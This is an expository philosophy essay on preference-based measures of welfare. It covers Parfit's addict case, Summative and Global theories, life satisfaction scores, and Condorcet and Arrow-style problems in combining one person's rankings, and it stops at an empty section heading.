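# Preference-based measures of welfare and their conflicts with a person's own interests

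## What it means to measure a life by preferences

A preference-based theory of welfare holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she prefers. Welfare, which philosophers also call well-being, is how well a life goes for the person living it, not how morally good or useful to others it is. For example, a spy who wrecks his health and his marriage in the service of his country may live an admirable life that is bad for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry uses the term for what is "non-instrumentally" good for a person, meaning good apart from what it leads to. A salary is therefore not part of anyone's welfare, though the things it buys may be.

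Many economists and a good share of moral philosophers accept some version of the view that welfare is getting what one prefers. Part of its appeal is that it seems to make welfare measurable. If the view is right, a list of someone's preferences and which of them were satisfied should be enough to build a welfare index, a single number or ranking for how well the person's life goes. But people prefer some things that do nothing for them and others that harm them, and getting what they want this morning may prevent them from getting what they want for the decade. It is far from obvious that such preferences can be combined into one index, or that the index would still measure welfare if they could.

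### The simplest version

In its simplest form, which Heathwood (2014) gives in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, the view is that getting what one wants is good in itself for a person, and wanting something that does not come about is bad. Most defenders add that stronger desires count for more. They agree less on whether a desire held for thirty years outweighs an equally strong one held for a week.

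"Satisfaction" has a technical meaning in this theory that is easily confused with the ordinary one. A preference is satisfied when the preferred thing comes about, whether or not the person knows of it or feels anything. If a man wants his colleagues to respect him and they do, his preference is satisfied even if he never notices. It is frustrated if they flatter him to his face and laugh at him in private, however content he feels.

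The bare theory needs at least one repair. A woman wants snow in the mountains only so that the skiing will be good on her coming trip. She has to cancel the trip, and then it snows. Heathwood points out that the snow does her no good, even though her desire has come true. The usual remedy is to count only intrinsic preferences, meaning preferences for something for its own sake. Her desire for snow then doesn't count, because she wanted snow only for the skiing.

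Most writers count only desires for things wanted for their own sake, without much argument, but Heathwood raises a doubt about this restriction. Suppose a father wants to see straight A's on his son's report card, and he does. That seems good for the father, but if he wants the grades only for what they lead to, the restriction excludes the benefit. A defender can reply that the father also wants his son's success for its own sake, and that the benefit comes from satisfying that desire. The reply is plausible, but it means that finding out what someone intrinsically wants will take more than asking them.

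Writers on welfare use "desire" and "preference" interchangeably, mostly without harm, but the two differ in one respect that matters for measurement. Fanciullo observes in *On Sense and Preference* that a preference, unlike a desire, is a comparison. Someone can want a cold glass of water and also want to catch a flight without preferring either, until they learn that fetching the water means missing the plane. Desires therefore form a list of items that one might add up, while preferences form a ranking.

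### Why people hold it

The view has two main rivals. Hedonism holds that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

The standard argument against the objective list is that a person's good must have some appeal for that person, a view philosophers call internalism about well-being. It is hard to believe that anyone could benefit a woman by giving her things that don't appeal to her and never will. Heathwood suggests that friendship and knowledge look like universal goods because nearly everyone wants them; for the rare person who truly has no interest in them, it is at least as plausible that they do no good as that they do. This won't persuade someone who finds it obvious that friendship and knowledge benefit even that person, and further argument probably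 won't settle the disagreement.

However, internalism supports the theory less than it may seem to. In the version that Heathwood takes from Peter Railton, what is good for someone must connect with what that person would find attractive *if rational and aware*, which can differ from what the person wants now. The principle also gives only a necessary condition for something to be good for a person. Something might have to appeal to me in order to benefit me, even if its appeal is only part of what makes it good for me.

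A related argument starts from the variety of what people want. Philosophy Now's *Preference Satisfaction and the Good* treats the view as a sensible default because attempts to rank competing values look hopeless and everyone wants their own preferences satisfied. On this account, stock car racing is as good as poetry if that is what someone prefers, and no one gets to look down on other people's preferences or override them for their own good. This is a strong reason to let people run their own lives, but a weaker reason to think that they always do well by getting their way, since one can oppose meddling with a friend's choices and still think the choices bad for him.

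The case against hedonism is stronger. The economist Harsanyi argues in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that people want actual money, success, love and respect, and would not settle for the illusion of having them even if they could never tell the difference. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give people any experiences they liked, raises the same problem for hedonism. It does not straightforwardly count against the preference view, because most people prefer a real life to the machine. Harsanyi adds that pleasure often follows desire. A fan enjoys the team's victory because he already wanted the team to win, and the same result would not please someone who did not care.

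Another argument starts from reasons for action. Suppose that the only thing people have reason to do is satisfy their own desires. Presumably, everyone also has some reason to look after their own interests. If a person's interests are just a matter of what that person desires, that would explain how both claims can be true. But the first premise is at least as contentious as the conclusion.

### From evidence of welfare to welfare itself

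Earlier philosophers mostly brought the view up to reject it. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates' opponent Callicles says that a man who wants to truly live should let his desires grow as large as they can and satisfy them all. Heathwood says the first in-depth discussion may be in *The Methods of Ethics*, by the Cambridge moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick thought the theory would be more promising if it were based on what a person would desire with perfect foresight of the result, but he ultimately did not accept that version either.

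Economists came to preferences separately, because they needed something to measure. In *Principles of Economics*, Alfred Marshall ties utility to desire but concedes that nobody can measure desires directly, so economists have to go by the price a person will pay to fulfil them. He used price as evidence of desire, which was itself evidence of something else.

A. C. Pigou, who did much to found welfare economics, placed welfare in a person's state of mind. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, Pigou (1951) says that welfare consists in satisfactions. By this he means satisfaction in the ordinary sense, a conscious state broader than pleasure. In 1912, according to *Good, Economic Welfare, and the National Dividend*, he had equated welfare with good. By 1951 he distinguished the two, and allowed that a government might rightly foster a situation with less welfare and more goodness.

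Pigou's distinction between desire and satisfaction matters most here. People sometimes mistakenly want things that disappoint them. Even without mistakes, the strength of a desire need not match the size of the satisfaction it leads to. He complained that some economists used "utility" for both. In one of his examples, two undergraduates with similar temperaments make the same tour of the Continent, one staying in youth hostels and the other in luxury hotels. Each is used to his own circumstances. Pigou saw no reason to suppose that the rich one has a better time, and he thought this was consistent with the fact that a person may, at any given moment, prefer to have more money.

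Harsanyi describes how later economists dropped happiness from their account of behavior. In 1871, W. S. Jevons took utility to measure happiness and held that people act to get the most of it. Starting with Vilfredo Pareto, and especially with John Hicks in 1939, economists explained behavior by preferences alone. This freed them from an outdated psychology and let them rely on something that shows up in publicly observable choices. Harsanyi himself went further and made preference the standard of a person's good, writing in 1977 that "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences" (quoted in Heathwood).

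This changed the doctrine as well as the method. For Pigou, a preference was evidence of welfare, and could be poor evidence. If welfare is instead defined as getting what one prefers, there is no independent standard to check preferences against, and the theory needs another way to explain how a person can want the wrong thing. Harsanyi appealed to the preferences a person would have with all the relevant information.

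### What a utility function records

"Utility" in plain English means usefulness, as Broome (1991) notes in *Utility*, and Jeremy Bentham used it for a thing's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. In modern economics, utility only represents how a person ranks options. Suppose a person can rank all the options consistently, so that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. A utility function u then assigns each option a number, with u(A) greater than u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. Harsanyi remarks that economics could, with some inconvenience, do without the word "utility".

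So a utility function does not by itself show what is good for anyone. Suppose two sisters, Ana and Ruth, have a sick father, and someone must sit up with him tonight. Ana can stay up all night, they can split the night, or Ruth can stay up all night.

| Option | Ana's utility | How good the night is for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Ana sits up all night | 3 | worst |
| They split the night | 2 | middling |
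| Ruth sits up all night | 1 | best |

Ana puts the options in this order because Ruth is exhausted. Ana knows that a night without sleep will be miserable and ruin her next day, and she still prefers it. Another woman in her place might sleep badly anyway and treasure the quiet hours with her father, so that the whole night really is the best of the three options for her. Both women have the utility function 3, 2, 1, but only the second gets what is best for her by getting her first choice.

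A common argument in economics holds that people choose only what they prefer and that satisfying a preference makes them better off, so their choices reveal their welfare. Fanciullo thinks this argument uses "preference" in two different senses, and he illustrates them with an example from Daniel Hausman. Jill drinks water with dinner because she promised her husband to stay sober. She prefers wine in the sense that it is what attracts her, but she prefers water in the sense that she settles on it after taking the promise into account. Fanciullo calls the first a genuine preference and the second a behavioral one, and argues that choices follow behavioral preferences while welfare depends on genuine ones. If he is right, a utility function inferred from Jill's behavior would rank water first and miss the preference that bears on how well her evening goes.

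There is a further limit on what the numbers carry. The figures 3, 2, 1 give only ordinal information: they tell us which option ranks higher. Replace them with 100, 99, 1 and nothing about Ana's ranking has changed. Cardinal information also tells us by how much. The standard way to get it, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s, is to ask about gambles. Set Ana's top option at 1 and her bottom one at 0. Then offer her a choice between splitting the night for certain and a lottery that gives her the top option with probability *p* and the bottom one otherwise. Her utility for splitting is the *p* at which she is indifferent, because at that point

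u(split) = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

If *p* is 0.9, the step from the bottom option to splitting is nine times the step from splitting to the top. A ranking would not show the relative sizes of these steps. But the choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, like the zero of the Celsius scale, so it makes no sense to say that one option has twice the utility of another. The method also doesn't put Ana's and Ruth's utilities on a common scale. And the numbers still describe what Ana prefers, whatever her reasons.

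Pigou was wary of putting numbers on satisfaction for a similar reason. Two pounds spent on a little more of one good may well give about twice the satisfaction of one pound spent on a little more of another. But nobody supposes that a whole income of £1,000 gives only a thousand times the satisfaction of the last pound. He concluded that we can compare satisfactions as greater or less, and compare the differences between them, but not measure them as we measure length.

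### One number, and two ways to get it wrong

Despite these cautions, there are several reasons to want a single index. A person choosing between two careers, and so between two lives, has to compare the lives as wholes, however many separate wishes each would satisfy or frustrate. Governments have to compare policies in the same way. Pigou wanted to be able to say that moving income from richer people to poorer ones increases satisfaction. He saw that without comparisons between people, an economist can call a change an improvement only when someone gains and nobody loses, and so cannot judge transfers. Utilitarians such as Harsanyi need to add or average welfare across everybody. Anyone who wants to build a machine that serves a person's good has to give it some quantity to increase.

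Adding welfare across people requires comparing one person's well-being with another's. This takes more information than the other uses of preferences do, and preferences may not provide it. Some theorists hold that preferences are our only source of information about well-being, a position known as ordinalism. A few of them try to derive comparisons between people from a person's preferences between whole lives, where each life includes the character of the person living it. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, argues that this attempt fails and that ordinalism rules out such comparisons, which he counts against ordinalism.

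Even for one person, building the index involves two tasks. The first is selecting which preferences count toward welfare. Leaving out the skier's wish for snow is a selection. So is any answer to what Barrett's *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* calls the scope problem, which is that many of the things people desire seem to lie outside their own welfare. The second task is combining the preferences that count into a verdict on the life. Selection could be described as giving some preferences a weight of zero, but the reason for the zero has nothing to do with the strength of the preference, and the skier may have wanted snow very badly.

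Two people can agree completely on which preferences count and still disagree about how well a life goes. Suppose a woman has to choose between thirty years on a single difficult piece of research, with many frustrated wishes along the way, and an easier life in which she gets most of what she wants from day to day. She prefers the research. One kind of theory adds up satisfied desires and subtracts frustrated ones, weighting each by its strength, and on that theory the easier life may well be better for her. Another kind goes by her preference between the two lives as wholes, so the research is better for her. Heathwood explains that the two rankings can differ because a person may prefer a life that contains less preference satisfaction.

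## The contented addict: adding up desires or judging the whole life

If welfare is a sum of satisfied desires, you can improve someone's life by giving them a new desire and then satisfying it. Parfit (1984) built a counterexample on this in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines telling someone who accepts such a theory that he is about to make their life go better, and then injecting them with an addictive drug. From then on, the person wakes each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if it isn't satisfied within an hour. Parfit provides ample supplies of the drug, so this never happens. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of the person's life goes on as before.

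Most people would turn this offer down, and would always regret the addiction if Parfit injected them anyway. But they would have little to complain about. They might dislike the thought of being addicted to anything, and they would have to remember to carry the drug with them. Parfit supposes that their wishes to avoid these things are much weaker than their desire for the drug each morning.

### The addict's sum

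Parfit calls a theory Summative if it adds up desires by their strength:

welfare = (total strength of satisfied desires) − (total strength of frustrated desires)

Here is the sum for the addict, with invented numbers. The drug changes nothing else in the person's life, so the ordinary desires contribute the same amount with or without it.

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary desires, net | 2,000 | 2,000 |
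| 1,000 satisfied morning desires at +8 each | 0 | 8,000 |
| Frustrated wish to be free of the drug | 0 | −500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 9,500 |

By this sum, Parfit has made the addict's life much better. The addict comes out ahead after 63 mornings, even though we assumed that the wish to be free is more than sixty times as strong as any one morning's desire. If we also credited the drug-free life with +500 for the satisfied wish not to be an addict, the addicted life would still win by 7,000. If we instead counted the regret afresh every day, at −3, each day would add 8 − 3 = 5, and the addict's total would keep rising for as long as the supplies last.

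Parfit remarks that the choice of unit makes no difference to a sum like this. The choice of zero would matter, because if we subtracted 9 from the number for each desire, every morning's injection would score −1 and the addiction would look very bad. A Summative theory therefore needs a real zero, presumably the absence of any desire, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles don't provide one.

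Parfit finds it implausible that the addiction is any benefit, and one need not be a hedonist to agree with him. He also thinks the case is like countless real ones, in which one way of living would satisfy more of a person's day-to-day desires but the person would prefer the other.

### Ignoring unwanted desires

The addict would rather not want the drug. That preference is a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. It suggests a simple repair, leaving out of the sum any desire the person would prefer not to have. This removes the 8,000 and leaves the −500, which seems right.

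But Parfit replies that the repair fails for pain. Someone in great pain has a very strong desire not to be in pain, and would also prefer not to have this desire, because a state they didn't mind would not be painful. So the repaired theory does not count the desire to escape the pain, and implies that great pain cannot be bad for anyone. This reply assumes that pain is bad because people dislike it. Parfit's evidence is that people who take certain drugs say their sensations feel the same as before but no longer bother them, and we would call such drugs effective painkillers.

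A defender might answer that the wish to stop minding the pain is a frustrated desire, so it still counts against the sufferer's welfare. This would preserve the conclusion that pain is bad, but it would be an odd way to measure how bad. A baby with an earache presumably has no wishes about its own desires, so the badness of its pain would depend on how much it wants the ache to stop, while the badness of an adult's identical earache would depend on how much he wants to stop minding it.

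Some philosophers count only second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) lists this among many other restrictions. Taken strictly, the view implies that a baby's earache is not bad for it, since a baby has no second-order desires. To avoid that, the view's defenders would have to appeal to what the baby would want if it could reflect.

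### Preferences about a whole life

Parfit allows that some other repair might work, but he thinks it simpler to stop counting day-to-day desires altogether. He calls a preference global if it is about one's whole life, or about some part of one's life considered as a whole, and local if it is not. A Global theory counts only global preferences. Before the injection, the addict prefers not to become addicted, and afterward prefers to be cured. Both global preferences go against the drug, so the addiction is bad for the addict. The morning desires do not count separately, because the person has already considered them in forming the global preference.

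Parfit's definition of a global preference is less clear than it looks. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, points out that *Reasons and Persons* opens with Parfit's recollection that he once hoped to become a philosopher. Few desires are bigger than that, but it is not about a whole life. The phrase "considered as a whole" also fails to exclude the addict's local desires, because this morning's injection is part of his life and he can consider it as a whole. Parfit seems to need a definition based on how a person forms the preference, namely after taking the relevant local desires into account, rather than on how much of a life it concerns.

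### Fifty excellent years or an endless life

Parfit has another argument against adding up, this time without a drug. Suppose he could have fifty years of extremely high quality, in which he would be very happy, achieve great things, and love and be loved by many people. Or he could live for an indefinite number of years in a life only just worth living, with nothing bad in it and a few small pleasures each day. If each excellent year adds 100 to the sum and each drab year adds 1 (the numbers are again invented), the fifty-year life totals 5,000, and the longer life overtakes it after 5,000 years.

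Parfit does not believe the endless life is better. He thinks he would probably prefer the fifty years whichever life he led, in which case a Global theory agrees with him. He describes the problem as a single-life version of what he calls the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with excellent lives.

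Heathwood notices that Parfit's preference for the fifty years undermines his own argument. A Summative theory counts all desires, including global ones. If Parfit spends the endless life wishing he had the fifty years instead, that constant frustration may well outweigh the small daily pleasures and make the life's total negative. To get the result Parfit objects to, we have to imagine that he has no preferences about the endless life as a whole.

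Even in that version, Heathwood thinks the endless life is better, and he argues for this in small steps. A hundred-year life in which each year is about 95 percent as good seems clearly better than the fifty excellent years. The same comparison can then be made between that life and one of two hundred years, each 95 percent as good as a year in the hundred-year life, and so on. If each life in the series is better than the one before it, the last must be better than the first. After ninety steps, a year is about 1 percent as good as it was at the start, and the life lasts about 6 × 10²⁸ years.

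Suppose that Parfit prefers each life to the one before but still prefers the fifty years to the last one. His preferences are then circular. Heathwood says that if a Global theory accepts them as they stand, it implies that the fifty years and the last life are each better than the other. If the theory first corrects them for consistency, he expects the preference for the fifty years to be dropped. But a person could equally keep that preference and conclude that somewhere in the series, doubling the length stopped being worth the loss in quality.

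Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, gives some reason to think that this could happen. He considers a view on which one life is better for a person than another if the person, having experienced both from the inside, would prefer the first to have been his actual life. Bramble thinks most people would have no preference between two lives that differ only in that one contains an extra short, mild headache, so the headache makes the life as a whole no worse, though it does make the person worse off while it lasts. One more drab day might likewise add nothing to a life that already contains a great many. However, he allows that a large number of headaches could make a life worse, with the person's preferences determining how many. The same would apply to drab days, so his view allows that someone might prefer the endless life.

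Heathwood suspects that people resist the endless life because they cannot picture it, an explanation he takes from the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who accepted a similar conclusion in 1927. This seems fair for a life of 6 × 10²⁸ years, but it also gives us reason to distrust our judgments about the later steps of the argument, which compare one unimaginable length of time with another. The two lives are therefore weaker evidence against adding up desires than the addict is.

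### Animals, children and passing judgments

A Global theory is hard to apply to anyone who has no global preferences. The utilitarian philosophers de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who think it more plausible that the good consists in mental states than in satisfied preferences, object that the theory "gives us no way of saying what is good for" beings who can't envisage their existence over long periods (quoted in Plant, 2026, *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*). Such beings include small children, some people with cognitive disabilities and probably most animals. In Plant's example, a man who is cold sets fire to his dog. The dog howls and suffers, but it has no view about its life as a whole, so on the Global theory the fire does not make it worse off.

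We could instead ask what the dog would prefer if it could think about its whole life. Plant replies that an enhanced dog would be a different judge with a different perspective, and that we could consult Mount Everest by the same method. The comparison with Everest seems unfair, since a dog has desires for the imagined judge to consider. A more natural answer is to count the dog's local desires directly, such as its desire for the burning to stop. But if local desires matter to a dog's welfare, defenders of the theory need to explain why they stop mattering in a person who also has an opinion about life as a whole.

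Parfit's explanation was that the person has already taken the local desires into account. That is a good reason to defer to a preference only if the person has thought it through, rather than kept it from childhood or formed it in a passing mood. Heathwood describes a person with a severe religious upbringing who regularly enjoys certain innocent pleasures but prefers not to have them. It would be best to lose the aversion, but if that isn't possible, Heathwood thinks the person does better to enjoy the pleasures and leave the weaker global preference frustrated. The addict's wish to be free is also weak, as Parfit describes it, but under the Global theory it still settles the matter because it is about the addict's life as a whole.

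### Being drawn to something and merely pursuing it

Heathwood's own solution keeps the adding up, which also helps a preference theory explain how people can knowingly sacrifice their own good, but changes which desires are added. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* he argues that "desire" has two senses, which roughly match Fanciullo's behavioral and genuine preferences. In the behavioral sense, a person wants whatever he is disposed to try to get, and one desire is stronger than another if he would choose its object over the other's. In the second sense, he wants only what genuinely attracts him, and a desire is stronger the more its object appeals to him. Heathwood counts only desires in the second sense toward welfare.

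Heathwood compares Parfit's addict to a man in an example by Warren Quinn, who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man doesn't enjoy the radio, look forward to it, or want to hear anything. It is hard to see what good it does him to have a room full of radios within reach. Parfit doesn't say whether the drug appeals to the addict, but Heathwood reads the case as one where it doesn't, because the addict seems to take the injection with no enthusiasm. On that reading, each morning's desire enters the sum at 0, not +8. The wish to be free still counts to the extent that the addict's condition bothers him, so the addiction is somewhat bad for him if it does and makes no difference to his welfare if it doesn't.

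The same change deals with some cases unrelated to drugs. Fred Feldman describes Lois, who overhears visitors at a museum saying how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and agrees. If we measure desires by choices, her desire not to be eaten is one of the strongest she has all day, since she would give up almost anything to avoid it, and the desire is satisfied. A behavioral sum would therefore imply that overhearing the remark did her enormous good. On Heathwood's theory it did her none, because she knows that dinosaurs are extinct and feels nothing at the prospect.

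A man who is giving up cigarettes craves them for a month and resists. At every moment he gets what he most wants in the behavioral sense, which is not to smoke, yet he would call it a terrible month. Heathwood's theory implies that it was, because he was attracted to smoking, not to abstaining. Quitting can still have been good for him over his whole life.

This makes welfare harder to measure, because people can choose things that don't attract them. Heathwood accepts this difficulty, and says that ease of measurement is not evidence that a theory of welfare is true. He also accepts that a being that pursued its goals without caring about any of them, as the chess computer Deep Blue did, would not benefit from achieving them.

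### An addict who likes the drug

But suppose the addict is attracted to the drug. He looks forward to the injection every morning and likes how it makes him feel for as long as the feeling lasts. The numbers in the table then measure attraction, and Heathwood's theory implies that the addiction benefits him, even if he wishes he didn't have it.

Heathwood accepts this. He points out that the case has none of the things that make addiction bad. The addict does not need ever larger doses, never worries about supplies, doesn't fall ill, and neglects nothing else in his life. A standard description of addiction requires it to interfere with a person's ordinary responsibilities and concerns, and this drug does not. Parfit has done something more like introducing a friend to a new food or hobby. Heathwood thinks the word "addiction" makes us assume something must be wrong.

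In the later guide to Parfit's appendix, Heathwood adds that the original case may not be possible. The addict wants the injection very badly, knows when he is getting it and still wants it then, yet supposedly feels no pleasure. But Parfit's own view in the appendix is that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it, which would make the injection pleasant. Heathwood thinks this view is true only when the desire is a genuine attraction. If he is right, Parfit's case needs an addict who isn't attracted to the drug, and that addict's morning desires do not count. If the drug does attract the addict, it also gives him pleasure, and it is less strange to say that he is better off.

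This is a good answer to the case as Parfit wrote it, but some discomfort remains, perhaps partly because of how the addict acquired the desire. Injecting people without their consent wrongs them whether or not it benefits them, and it is easy to confuse being wronged with being made worse off. The remaining disagreement is about the wish to be free. Heathwood counts this wish, so on his view the addiction would be bad for the addict if he hated his condition at −10 a day. But Heathwood rejects the idea that the wish has special authority because it concerns the addict's life as a whole. Someone who thinks that people are entitled to decide what sort of life is good for them will find this hard to accept.

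### Life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10

Many surveys ask for something like a global judgment. A typical question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?", with answers from 0 for "not at all" to 10 for "completely". The UK Treasury uses life satisfaction as its main measure when it appraises policies by their effect on wellbeing. Some philosophers, most prominently L. W. Sumner, have held that a person's welfare consists in being satisfied with their life, and have presented this view as a rival to preference theories.

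Plant argues that the life satisfaction theory of well-being is the same as Parfit's Global theory. On both views, people have the final say about what makes their own lives go well, and what matters is their view of their life as a whole. In his view, people can judge how their life is going only by comparing how they want it to go with how it is actually going.

The obvious reply is that whether a preference is satisfied depends on what happens, while life satisfaction is an attitude that may rest on a mistake. A man who doesn't know that his wife is having affairs may be very satisfied with his life, although it is not the life he wants. Plant answers that this contrast doesn't always hold. Some preference theories require only that people believe they are getting what they want, and Sumner does not count satisfaction that would disappear if the person learned the truth.

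This may be enough to bring the two theories together, but a survey cannot apply Sumner's condition. If the deceived husband answers 9, the survey records that answer unchanged. The score is at best evidence of whether someone's global preferences are satisfied, and its reliability depends on what the person knows. It works fairly well for Parfit's addict, who would probably give the same answer as before the injection or a slightly lower one, and 1,000 satisfied mornings would not raise it.

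The scores also depend on standards that people can change. In one of Plant's examples, you decide on Monday that all that matters in life is having studied some philosophy, which you have done, so your life could not be going better. On Tuesday, with nothing else changed, you decide that all that matters is being King of England, so your life could not be going worse. Plant treats this example and the dog as reasons to reject the theory. He still considers the surveys useful, but not the ideal measure of welfare.

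The scores can also fail as a preference-based index when people know the facts and keep their standards steady. Parfit's Global theory compares lives by which one a person would prefer, while the survey measures how satisfied someone is with the life they have. The woman who chose thirty years of difficult research over an easier life might answer 6 every year, because the work rarely goes as well as she hopes. In the easier life she might have answered 8 and still wished that she had done the research. If she would prefer the research whichever life she led, the Global theory implies that it is the better life for her, even though its score is lower.

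## One person, several rankings: from Arrow's theorem to survey weights

Parfit's Global theory relies on each person to combine their own preferences. But people often judge the same choice from several standpoints, and they may not always be able to combine the resulting rankings into one. Someone who can't has no overall preference that a Global theory could use.

Suppose Helen, a biochemist with two small children, has job offers from the local school, a university, and a public health agency two hours away. She ranks the offers separately as a parent, a scientist and a citizen.

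| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a parent | school | university | agency |
| As a scientist | university | agency | school |
| As a citizen | agency | school | university |

A simple rule would be to prefer one job to another if it is better from at least two of the three standpoints. By this rule Helen prefers the school to the university, because the school is better for her children and does more for the public. She prefers the university to the agency as a parent and as a scientist. So she should prefer the school to the agency. But she ranks the agency above the school as a scientist and as a citizen, so the rule makes her preferences circular.

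The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this pattern among voters in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that the outcome of such a cycle can depend on the order of the comparisons. If Helen first compares the school with the university, and then the winner with the agency, she ends up at the agency. If she starts with the university and the agency, she ends up at the school. If she starts with the school and the agency, she ends up at the university. No utility function can represent her preferences, since it would have to satisfy u(school) > u(university) > u(agency) > u(school).

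### Seventeen students out of sixty-two

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, tested whether people ever choose like this. He described three hypothetical marriage partners to 62 college students. From highest to lowest, the partners ranked x, y, z in intelligence; y, z, x in looks; and z, x, y in wealth. The students compared two partners at a time, on different occasions, and could not answer that they were indifferent.

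Seventeen of the students, or 27 percent, chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. Someone who always took the partner who was better in two respects out of three would make these choices.

The 27 percent alone is weak evidence that students were counting respects. Two of the eight ways to answer three such questions are cycles, so students who flipped coins would produce cycles 25 percent of the time. But coin flippers' cycles would go in either direction equally often, whereas all seventeen students' cycles went in the direction that counting respects would produce. The chance of that happening by luck is about 1 in 130,000, so it seems likely that a minority of the students really were counting.

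May concluded that utility theory cannot reflect people's preferences in many economic situations, even approximately. That conclusion is too broad to draw from choices about hypothetical marriages, especially since 45 of the 62 students gave consistent answers. Some cycles also come from carelessness. In 1957 the sociologist Arnold Rose published an experiment in which 74 students compared the seriousness of 13 crimes, two at a time. He counted 341 cycles, and 336 more when the same students repeated the task two months later, but over 90 percent of the original cycles did not recur. The ones that did involved crimes the students had rated as very close, and Rose thought the students were probably indifferent and picked at random.

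More recent evidence also suggests that cycles are uncommon. Wang, He and He (2021), in *Transitive mate preferences*, asked participants to choose repeatedly between pairs of potential romantic partners, for both short-term and long-term relationships. They compared four models of choice that exclude cyclical preferences with four that allow them. The models without cycles explained the choices better overall, and few participants showed any cycles. This doesn't contradict May's older experiment, because he designed his three partners so that the criteria would conflict in a circle. Most people seem to reach a consistent ranking most of the time. It is unclear how they do it, and whether someone building a welfare index could copy their method.

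### Arrow's conditions inside one person

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is not confined to majority rule. His theorem is about deriving one ranking for a society from the rankings of its members, but we can put Helen's standpoints in place of the members. His conditions then become these:

1. The procedure works whatever Helen's rankings from each standpoint turn out to be.
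2. It always produces an overall ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If Helen ranks one job above another from every standpoint, she ranks it above the other overall.
4. No single standpoint settles the overall ranking every time she has a strict preference from it. Arrow called a person with that power a dictator.
5. Her overall ranking of any two jobs depends only on how she ranks those two from each standpoint, and not on where she places any other job.

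If there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority rule fails because it produces the cycle. Helen could avoid cycles by ranking options by what is best for her children and using the other standpoints only to break ties, but that would make her parental ranking a dictator.

She could also give each job 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third. With the rankings in the table above, every job gets 6 points. Suppose she then finds out that the agency has an excellent nursery, and as a parent moves it up to second place, above the university. The totals become 7 for the agency, 6 for the school and 5 for the university. This breaks the fifth condition, because the school is now ahead of the university although Helen has not changed her mind about those two jobs from any standpoint.

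Some of the conditions are easier to give up for one person than for a society. A political dictator overrides other people, but if Helen always puts her children first, she wrongs nobody by neglecting herself as a scientist. Her rule is still implausible as an account of what most parents want, because it implies that she would give up her whole career for a job that gets her home five minutes earlier. A parent who did prefer that would have a valid overall ranking, and Arrow's theorem would not prevent us from measuring her welfare by it.

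### Values that leave gaps

Arrow assumed that each ranking covers every pair of options. People's values are often less complete than this, and Binder, in *Plural identities and preference formation*, asks what happens when a person has to combine rankings with gaps in them. Her central example uses only letters, but it could arise as follows. Helen now has offers from four laboratories:

| | Vaccine research | Enzyme research |
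|---|---|---|
| Leeds | x | y |
| Oslo | w | z |

As a parent, Helen can compare two jobs in the same city by their working hours, but she doesn't know how to compare a childhood in Leeds with one in Oslo. In this role, she ranks job x over job y and job z over job w. As a scientist, she can compare two laboratories in the same field but can't say whether vaccines or enzymes are the better subject. In this role, she ranks y over z and w over x.

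When Helen ranks a pair of jobs from only one standpoint, it seems reasonable for her to follow that ranking. She then prefers x to y as a parent, y to z as a scientist, z to w as a parent, and w to x as a scientist, so her overall preferences form a cycle. Her standpoints conflicted over every pair of jobs in the majority case, but here they never conflict, because she never ranks the same pair from both. Binder proves that with at least two standpoints and at least four options, no procedure can handle every combination of incomplete rankings, follow a standpoint whenever it is the only one that ranks a pair, and always avoid cycles.

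She also considers a weaker requirement, that for each pair of options some standpoint settles the matter when the others give no ranking. If we add that overall preferences must be transitive, and that an option can't lose its place by gaining support, then one standpoint settles everything, including what the person has no preference about. This is stricter than Arrow's dictatorship, which allows other standpoints to break the dictator's ties. If Helen's parental standpoint had this role, she could not have an overall preference between the enzyme jobs in Leeds and Oslo, even though the Leeds laboratory is clearly better and she has no parental reason to turn it down.

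Binder shows that people whose values are consistent enough can safely prefer one option to another if they rank it higher from at least one standpoint and lower from none. Their values are consistent enough if, whenever they rank x over y from one standpoint and y over z from the same standpoint or another, they also rank x over z from at least one. Helen's rankings of the four research jobs fail this condition, because she cannot compare x with z either as a parent or as a scientist.

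This rule never produces a cycle. Suppose that under the rule Helen prefers x to y and y to z. By consistency, she ranks x over z from some standpoint. If she also ranked z over x from another, then, since she ranks x over y from some standpoint, consistency would require her to rank z over y from some standpoint. But under the rule she prefers y to z only if she has no such ranking. So she doesn't rank z over x from any standpoint, and she prefers x to z.

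The rule is not much use as a welfare index, though, because it doesn't rank two options when standpoints conflict over them. Helen's original rankings of the school, the university and the agency satisfy the consistency condition, but her standpoints conflict over every pair, so the rule leaves all three unranked. One can always fill the gaps in such a ranking without creating a cycle, but there is generally more than one way to do so, and her values don't determine which to use.

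### Whether a value can change its mind

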